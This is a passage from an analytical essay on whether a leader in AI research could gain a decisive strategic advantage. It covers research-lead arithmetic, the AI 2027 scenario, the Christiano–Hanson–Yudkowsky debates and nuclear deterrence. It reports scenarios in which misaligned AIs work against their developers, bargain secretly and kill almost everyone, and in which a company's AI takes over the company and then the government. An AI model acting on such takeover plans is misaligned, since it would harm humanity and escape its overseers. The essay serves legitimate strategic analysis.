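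He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas private. Now suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind providing 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushing the second car equally hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

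In the invented example above, the leader is 10 discoveries ahead after five years, which is 33 days of a rival's progress. If every project and the public suddenly become ten times faster, a rival makes 1,100 discoveries a year and can cover the same gap in about three days. The leader's advantage now grows by 20 discoveries a year instead of two, but the leader would still need four and a half years to regain a 33-day lead.

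Kokotajlo concluded that unless the leader produced a large part of all progress itself, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that such leads were reasonably common, but he gave up the claim that a leader would have a good chance of keeping one. When a commenter said the core claim still held, he agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but said the reasoning now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

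The review lists several forces that might still lengthen a lead: lobbying for rules that hold competitors back, the talent and investment that a known leader attracts, and products that improve as more people use them. Kokotajlo also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

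He also reported that Christiano found such an advantage plausible for a major country, but not for anything as small as a company. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after its own AI had taken over the company.

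### Leads in months and leads in research steps

The car analogy can be turned into a formula. Let *p* be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds in-house, and let *X* be the number of times faster that progress has become. As in the review, each project's private research speeds up in proportion to the ideas it can use. Public ideas raise both projects equally, so only private research widens the gap between them. While the total stock of ideas and the pace of progress grow *X* times, the gap in ideas grows only *X*^*p* times. The lead in months is the gap divided by the pace, so it changes by a factor of

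*X*^*p* ÷ *X* = *X*^(*p* − 1).

This approximation works best when the lead is small compared with the total stock of ideas. For a project that starts three years ahead, it gives:

| Ideas the leader finds in-house | Lead once progress is 10 times faster | Its worth at the old pace | Lead once progress is 100 times faster | Its worth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.6 months | 3 years | 11 days | 3 years |
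| 10% | 4.5 months | 4 years | 17 days | 5 years |
| 30% | 7 months | 6 years | 6 weeks | 12 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 9 years | 3.6 months | 30 years |
| All | 3 years | 30 years | 3 years | 300 years |

If a decisive lead requires thirty years of progress at the old pace, a tenfold acceleration is enough only if the leader makes all the discoveries itself. With a hundredfold acceleration, it has to make half of them. Kokotajlo suggested a share of 30%, which falls well short in both cases, but he meant the share at the start, and it might rise as the leader's AI took over its research.

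Even in the top row, the leader's ideas stay ahead by three years of progress at the old pace, but it has only 11 days to use that advantage before a rival reaches its present position. Faster research would not by itself make ships sail faster or concrete set sooner, so a short lead could be useless for any plan that involves moving armies or building factories.

If the follower repeats the leader's path with its own AI and similar computing power, and neither learns much from outside, the lead should stay the same length in months. If the acceleration comes from things both can use, such as published methods or better chips that anyone can buy, the lead stays the same number of research steps and so shrinks in months. If the follower has less computing power and takes longer on each step, the lead can grow even in months.

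Unlike a gap in research between laboratories, a fixed release delay doesn't change as research speeds up. If a company or a regulator holds each system back for six months, the wait stays six months. Kokotajlo's correction therefore weakens the case that a rival laboratory will fall far behind, but not the case that people who depend on released systems will.

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post about safety researchers outside the leading AI companies, gives figures for this second group. The figures come from a forecasting model and show how many times faster AI makes software research at three dates, with the newest internal system and with older ones.

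| Date in the forecast | Newest internal system | System from 3 months earlier | System from 6 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a constant three-month delay, insiders do research about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast in February 2029 and 20 times as fast in May. According to the post, these figures probably overstate the gap, because AI helps with much of the outsiders' work less than it helps with software research.

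On the same forecast, a rival laboratory that was three months behind in June 2028 would be only three days behind in February 2029 if its lag stayed fixed in research steps, because research goes thirty times faster by then. The leader's own research speed was only about a tenth lower three days earlier. The same starting lag therefore gives the leader a ninefold advantage if it stays fixed in calendar time, but almost none if it stays fixed in research steps.

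Real leads seem to have become shorter when measured in months. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the group's index of language-model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads would shorten like this if they stayed the same number of research steps while progress sped up, but they could also have shortened because more companies had learned to build good models. The index also ranks only released systems, so it doesn't measure how long each developer was ahead in private.

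### A leader that keeps its best systems in-house

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and then led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might take over its own research. The scenario is their best guess, so its figures are not evidence, but it gives a detailed account of what a private lead might do.

The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind. In January 2027 its system Agent-2 is tripling the speed of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing the danger but also wanting to concentrate on its own research. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what the system can do. Britain's agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment covers only deployment outside the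 company, so the British learn nothing about Agent-2. In July, rival American companies release systems nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January.

In the scenario AI 2027, China's leading project, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August China is only two months behind. A finished AI system is a file, so one theft can give a rival the results of years of private research. That is a much larger leak than Kokotajlo allowed for in 2019. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a theft of this kind was "quite plausible".

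Even with the stolen system, DeepCent progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. In August its AI multiplies the speed of its research by 10, while OpenBrain's multiplies it by 25. If OpenBrain keeps racing, China is three months behind by November. The lead, measured in months, grows while research accelerates. This is the opposite of what happened in Kokotajlo's correction, because the leader's own AI now does nearly all of its research and public research hardly matters.

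OpenBrain's lead still does not let it dominate China. In the ending where it keeps racing, the United States and China both build superintelligent AI, and the two misaligned AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. Their joint successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down its best system because of evidence that the system is working against it. The replacement is safer but weaker, and by December 2027 OpenBrain's lead is gone. It regains the lead because the US government has merged the trailing American companies' computing power into OpenBrain's project, raising the project's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. By February 2028 OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200, against 150 for DeepCent. This branch ends with a world government under "obvious US control", after the two countries' AIs have secretly bargained over the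 future. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore come closest to describing a single winner in the branch where the leader loses its private lead and rebuilds it with computing power. Rebuilding it also requires a coalition of a kind Kokotajlo had thought would be hard to organise.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use their resources to speed it up. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he notes that the best openly available models in the scenario are a year or two behind the leaders, which is about as long as the explosion takes. When the leading systems pass human level, the open ones are therefore only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025, and too weak to act as a check. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that there is also a commercial reason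 to hold models back, since a company gains little by selling competitors a tool that could speed up their research.

Kokotajlo's later writing is more concerned with secrecy from the public than with secrecy from rivals. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, posted in 2025, he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, government intervention and competitors trying harder to catch up.

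He had once thought openness would do harm by intensifying the race. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He again cited the Manhattan Project, which had kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If the same happens with AGI, secrecy will do less to slow a foreign rival than to free a company's leaders and a few officials from domestic checks. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published an essay by Alex Kastner on how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world.

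In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, that letting AI improve itself as fast as possible would be "a power grab" even if the company kept perfect control, because its chief executive might become able to "puppet" the US government. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments instead delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan relies on both countries being far more open about their AI research.

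## The case that competitors stay close behind

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that no project is likely to get far ahead, because somebody will already be using a slightly weaker AI that arrived a little earlier. The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar conclusion ten years before, because he thought innovation came in many small pieces, too many for one team to find alone. Both expected very fast change, with many projects sharing in it.

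### Christiano's slightly weaker AI

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of 3 or 4% a year, the economy takes about twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so the economy would already be growing around five times as fast as usual before the most dramatic phase began. Christiano thought the gap between merely very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI would probably last years.

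Christiano argued that because many developers are competing to make AI useful, its usefulness should rise in small steps even if some technical measure leaps. An AI that could take over the world would therefore have a predecessor that could do almost as much. If a project can raise the money to train the stronger system, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained the weaker one and collected six months of enormous profits. He applied the same reasoning to war, where a rival could have spent less money earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to seize what the later project owned.

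Whether an older system can do "almost as much" research as the newest one depends on how steep progress is. On the earlier model's figures, a system six months older does about 70% as much research as the newest one if output doubles once a year, but less than 2% as much if it doubles every month. Most people would call the older system slightly weaker only in the first case.

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful systems have weaker predecessors but thought the predecessor might come only hours earlier and be of little use. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile that could almost do so. He also doubted that competitors would be working on the right thing. When the Wright brothers succeeded, for example, most funding for transport research was going elsewhere.

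Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress, replied that such cheap victories happen mostly in neglected fields, and that spending on AI would grow until very little was neglected. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Hanson's many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued, in late 2008, about a sudden AI takeover. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main improvements private until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

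The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext, videoconferencing and email. It seemed well placed to improve itself beyond everyone else's reach, if any small group could, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

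Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because inventions like the mouse did not make him much cleverer, and so did little to help him invent better ones. An AI that improves AI, however, is improving the researcher.

Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Neither estimate covers a leader that widens its lead over several months while its rivals can see it happening.

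In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson wrote that the main reason he could see to expect one project to get far ahead was unusually "lumpy" progress, meaning progress that comes in a few large advances. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness, because DeepMind's program played better without any human knowledge of Go. Hanson answered that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big ones happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

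Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields show almost the same distribution. A field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to show the usual distribution. He admitted that the test would fail if citations reflected a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance.

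The test also misses what Kokotajlo worried about. Nobody can cite work that is kept secret, and a hundred small improvements kept inside one laboratory can give it as large a lead as one big discovery. A reader of Hanson's post made the related point that many small improvements to the atomic bomb each left its explosive yield at zero but together raised it to 22 kilotons.

Small innovations therefore keep rivals close only if they spread. When they do, faster progress can even help the follower. Kokotajlo's correction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* implies that a lead built on mostly public ideas amounts to fewer months as progress accelerates.

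In 2008, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Information leaks, shared standards and reliance on each other's products narrow the gap. He thought farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more easily. After life began, one form of it seems to have eliminated every other.

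One factor on the list supports the argument about release intervals. Hanson noted that the longer competitors work before anyone scores their performance, the more their scores vary. Suppose two equally good laboratories each make one month of progress a month on average, with an independent random variation of half a month. After *T* months, the typical gap between them is

0.5 × √(2*T*) months of progress.

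That is 1.7 months of progress after half a year and 3.5 months after two years. If each release lets the other laboratory copy whatever it missed, waiting longer between releases lets a larger gap build up, but waiting four times as long only doubles the gap.

### Four positions compared

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models disagreements about AI risk, has a table comparing the public views of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson with those of a generic sceptic. The table defines "human level" as AI that can do almost all the economically relevant information work that people do.

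| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI jump around human level, apart from improving itself? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, after complete doublings that take about a year | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
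| Will many comparably powerful systems exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the explosion and with Hanson about the number of powerful systems. Only the question of a jump divides the four in the same way as the number of systems does, so a reader might conclude that nobody can get far ahead without a jump.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump as making concentration very likely, but also describes how a few projects could dominate without one. The fixed costs of advanced AI might keep most competitors out, and leaders might reinvest their profits in hardware or absorb the projects behind them. Fast growth would make concentration more likely, because AI research would probably speed up more than the human institutions reacting to it. But followers gain if imitation is easier than invention or if AI systems can easily trade improvements.

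Hanson's argument that competitors would stay close behind holds only if they can copy new ideas within weeks. If AI capability doubled every month, roughly in step with an economy like the one Hanson expects, a rival three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capability.

### Copying a finished system

None of the four rows concerns release dates, which matter more for AI Impacts' reply to the argument about cheap copying. AI Impacts replied that new copies usually replace something only slightly worse, and that people switch gradually because everyone already has something nearly as good.

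Suppose a million computers each run a copy of a program worth 100 units, and a new version worth 102 replaces every copy. The total value rises by 2%, the same as on a single computer, because the number of copies cancels out. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump that exists for some other reason but is unlikely to create one.

AI Impacts gives a similar reply to an argument about computing power. Searching for a design for AGI probably takes more computing power than training one, and training takes more than running it. A project with enough computing power for the search could run vast numbers of copies as soon as it succeeded. AI Impacts replies that those copies would still be replacing slightly worse software, though it thinks it may have missed a stronger version of the computing power argument.

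Both replies depend on somebody already using the slightly worse program, which a long release interval prevents. Suppose a developer improves its program from 100 to 150 units in 25 equal steps and releases only the last version. No step improves the program by more than 2%, but customers get a 50% improvement at once. A rival laboratory with a private program at 140 is still only ten units behind.

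Christiano accepted part of this in his debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, but in steps whose size depended on when developers chose to release new systems. He also thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day changed their minds.

### Spending more to cross a threshold

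Higher costs can also offset the gain from crossing a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of a faster gun that is a hundred times more useful but costs almost a hundred times as much.

Imagine an army that can afford 10,000 ordinary guns. A fast gun is as useful as 100 ordinary ones, but at first it costs as much as 10,000. Its cost halves every year, so between six and seven years later it costs as much as 100 ordinary guns and starts to be worth buying. The army can then afford 100 fast guns, which make it no stronger than before. A year later it can afford 200 and is twice as strong. The army's strength grows steeply once fast guns are worth buying, but it doesn't jump, and a rival whose costs are a year behind has half the army's strength.

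Software differs from guns because most of the extra cost may go into developing it. If so, the winner pays that cost once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Its investors might earn no more than usual even while its rivals face thousands of copies at once. The reply about copying doesn't help here, because a slightly worse program that falls just below a real threshold is a hundred times less useful.

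AI Impacts calls its reply theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. It also doubts that matching human ability would be a threshold of this kind, because people differ widely in skill and AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times.

Yudkowsky expects a threshold in the feedback from AI to AI research, and compares it to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in design can determine whether a reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001 more, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

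Christiano replied that an AI able to improve itself explosively in a month would arrive years before one able to do so in a day, and that the slower AI was the one that mattered. If he is right, the contest starts earlier, when rivals have more time to respond.

### Why developers might release early

A developer that holds back a system gives up what it could have earned by selling it, and a rival can soon make those sales instead. A rival *L* months behind overtakes the leader's last release after *L* months, so the leader has to release again within about that time to keep the best product on the market.

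This limits how long the intervals in the earlier model could be. With a lag of three months, competition for customers would shorten the interval from six months to about three. The largest gap between the two projects' products would then be six months of progress, twice the lag between their private systems, instead of nine. Developers could still all agree to wait, but each would gain by breaking the agreement first, and the temptation would grow with the number of competitors.

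Commercial pressure cannot shorten a delay that the law imposes on everyone. Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything companies can sell, largely because of regulation. In his example, a company has technology that can drive a car safely, but regulators would not approve the car until years after the same technology had ended the world. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would be so restrictive, and pointed to uses such as factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips. One permissive country with a large economy could be enough to bring the weaker AI into use.

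A bigger problem is that projects may come to gain more from using their innovations than from selling them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that this becomes more likely as growth speeds up, and that projects will keep more secrets as a result.

Suppose a developer can use a unit of computing power to serve customers and earn enough to buy two units six months later. It could instead put the unit into research, where its value doubles as often as research output does. If output doubles once a year, one unit becomes the equivalent of 1.4 in six months, so selling is better. If output doubles every three months, one unit becomes the equivalent of four, so the developer should keep the system for its own research. In this example, the incentive to sell disappears once output doubles faster than every six months. Commercial pressure to sell would therefore be strong while progress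 was moderate but might fail when progress was steep, which is when a long interval between releases would do the most damage.

If a developer stopped selling, however, its rivals could, for the same reason, use their own unreleased systems for research, so they would not be left with only old products.

### Which premises survive

These objections are compatible with steep progress, since Christiano and Hanson both expect growth far faster than anything in the past. Long intervals between releases are plausible if regulation or caution holds back every developer at the same time, or if research is more profitable than sales. Customers, and governments that depend on commercial AI, could then face a sudden jump in AI capability.

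The claim that a competing laboratory would have to rely on its last release is weak. Unless something stops the laboratory from using its private systems, only the lag between those systems and the leader's matters. Christiano and Hanson give reasons to expect a short lag, but neither shows that it would be short enough to prevent a decisive strategic advantage if progress were very steep.

Whether a lead would be decisive, and whether the leader could act on it in time, depends partly on what AI everyone else already has. In Christiano's scenario, other people would already be using very powerful AI when the leader emerged, and could defend themselves with it. A leader that emerged after years of withheld releases would face the same resistance from rival laboratories but much less from everyone else.

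## The case that a lead in AI would not bring domination

A government or company could have far better AI than anyone else and still be unable to make its rivals obey. It would have to turn the AI into weapons or influence, and in the meantime rivals could defend themselves or strike first. People who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive often accept that the lead could be large.

In the earlier model, a leader needs *A* months to turn its advantage into control. Suppose a rival notices what is happening after *N* months, and then needs *K* months to mount an effective defence or attack. The leader succeeds only if

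*A* < *N* + *K*.

A rival might be able to counter the leader without catching up in AI, for example by building more missiles or finding a way to cut the power to the leader's data centres, so *K* can be much shorter than the lag between the two projects. If the leader takes three years to build a new weapon, and a rival notices after one year and can counter it in 18 months, even a five-year lead in AI is not enough. But a weapon that is ready within a month might work before the rival notices it.

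The advantage also has to be worth using. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an "overwhelming" one, which makes victory almost certain with almost no harm to the winner. A country that was almost sure to win might still hold back if it expected to lose several of its own cities.

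### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made, and it also had the world's largest economy. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

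One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to figures its government later declassified, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of them was assembled. A team of about 39 people needed two days to assemble one, and until 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one.

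Even a larger stockpile might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

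In the inequality, *N* was zero, because Soviet spies had reported on the bomb before anyone used it. The Soviet Union needed 49 months to build its own, but it already had an army that could threaten America's allies. *A* was longer than the entire American monopoly, since the Harmon committee did not think the United States could force a surrender even near the monopoly's end.

American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

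The United States never seriously attempted domination while it alone had nuclear weapons, so the case does not prove that domination was impossible. It sent most of its soldiers home after the war, and Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again. A more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and issued ultimatums, and a misaligned AI might have no scruples at all.

Each atomic bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium from enormous plants, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI system as often as its hardware allows. But if those copies design a new weapon, someone still has to build it.

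### Why power takes longer than capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays of this kind will limit AI's effects in general. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, even if researchers keep improving its methods quickly. Companies have to turn the methods into useful products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about an AI's intelligence than about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".

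The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping one source of power for another. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of training and managing workers.

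Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice and correction. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades because unreliable cars could not safely practise on public roads at a large scale.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that self-improving AI would not remove such limits. The limits lie outside the AI, so a better technical design cannot overcome them.

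But anyone trying to dominate the world would not have to wait for a whole economy to reorganise. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb about three years after it began, because a government gave one organisation whatever it asked for. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues, similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals, when the boldest users will set the pace. In the scenario Alexander and his colleagues describe, the users who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

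Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the subject is domination. Sullivan (2026) argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that armed forces adopt AI faster than businesses because war rewards small advantages, taxpayers and civilians bear the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy hides failures. For example, AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The accuracy of those targets is unknown and hotly disputed.

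Software that picks targets for existing aircraft can spread quickly, but new aircraft still take years. Suppose a weapon needs ten years of research and three years of construction. If AI made the research a hundred times faster, it would take about five weeks, but the total would fall only from 13 years to a little over three. To reduce it much further, AI would have to speed up construction too.

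### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one great power dominate another. A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do unbearable damage in return. A state can have this ability, called a second-strike capability, without being its rival's equal. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

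In the same interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

In practice an attacker would probably need some of each. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements for a successful strike:

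- stop the rival from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos, which usually takes almost a direct hit
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome the attacker's own reluctance to kill millions of people

The first five leave very little room for error. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Missile defence can make up for some misses, but a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 95% of those would let ten through.

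The attacker cannot rehearse the strike on the real target. It can practice hunting its own submarines or quietly follow a rival's, but it cannot test sinking a rival's submarine or blocking a real launch order without risking the war it is preparing for. A failed test would also show the rival what to fix. The first full trial therefore has to be the attack itself, and every part must work within minutes.

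AI could run much better simulations, but a simulation can be wrong about procedures the rival keeps secret. One wrong assumption could also let many launchers survive at once, so failures to destroy them would not be independent. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it wants. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for the break-even point. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack. A first strike breaks even when

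π*V* = (1 − π)*D* + *I*.

If *I* is small, a strike with a 90% chance of success breaks even when winning is worth a ninth of the damage from retaliation. At 50%, winning has to be worth as much as the damage. Most governments would think losing their largest cities far outweighed anything they could win, so they would need to be almost certain of success. A leader who wanted world domination above everything else, or an AI that did not care about cities, might accept much worse odds.

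The same model assumes that a race to AGI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate in every domain. This takes for granted that the winner could overcome the loser's deterrent, but a country that loses the race still has its missiles until somebody finds a way to stop them.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and command networks

Submarines are the hardest of these weapons to find. Winter-Levy explained that they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But an attacker would need vast numbers of sensors, some of them in waters that the rival patrols. The rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers.

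The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well at times between the 1960s and 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Even then, the United States would have had to destroy every other Soviet weapon at the same moment. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

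Pimpale is less confident, and thinks deterrence has held because a disarming strike is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, laser satellites to detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against it.

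Pimpale's argument depends on what each side has to spend. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale imagines the interceptor's price falling to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That would be a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two cost the same.

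Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51% of their money on making products and running launches, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, mainly because of research and testing, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

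Russia and China use mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles. Lalwani said they move often and hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. The satellites that search for submarines could also search for these launchers, and a truck is easy to destroy once an attacker has its exact position. Launchers are probably easier to find than submarines, but an attack that destroyed every launcher would still fail if it missed one submarine.

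Delaney notes that states can keep their nuclear command networks completely separate from the internet, which makes a disabling cyberattack very difficult. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack an early-warning system, but thinks AI might find flaws that would delay its warnings or make officials distrust them. A few minutes of doubt could matter, because a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

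*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster military AI could leave leaders so little time in a crisis that they hand launch decisions to AI. A country that feared losing contact with its forces might also let commanders fire without orders. Either change would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely.

### If research outruns the defences

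Lalwani said that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Countermeasures take time, and Stefanick's estimate of 20 years assumes roughly the present pace of science. If AI made submarine detection improve ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two.

In *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a similar example, in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines went on its first deployment, sensing would be 50 years more advanced than planners expected it to be by the end of that submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speedup, and they stress that nobody can yet forecast AI's effect on science.

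If the only defence is a new kind of submarine, *K* could be longer than ten years. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. But a rival could also buy decoys, put more launchers on the roads or raise its level of alert, and these measures might take only months. Pimpale thinks they would work only for a while, because a leader with cheaper production could overcome each one for less than the rival spent on it.

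*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that automated military research could put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals, though the country would still have to overcome their nuclear weapons. If research were fast enough, a lead of a few months could amount to the thirty years of progress that Kokotajlo thought decisive. But in those few months, a leader could gain thirty years of designs and still be unable to build even one large satellite constellation.

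### Attacks that need no factories

Cyber weapons avoid this problem because they are software. An AI that found a flaw could exploit it on thousands of machines within hours, so *A* could be shorter than the time a rival needs to notice. But the attack would also have to prevent retaliation, and the leader would have to stay in control after the victim's engineers began repairs. A cyberattack that switched off a country's power for a week would do terrible damage, but the country's submarines at sea could still retaliate.

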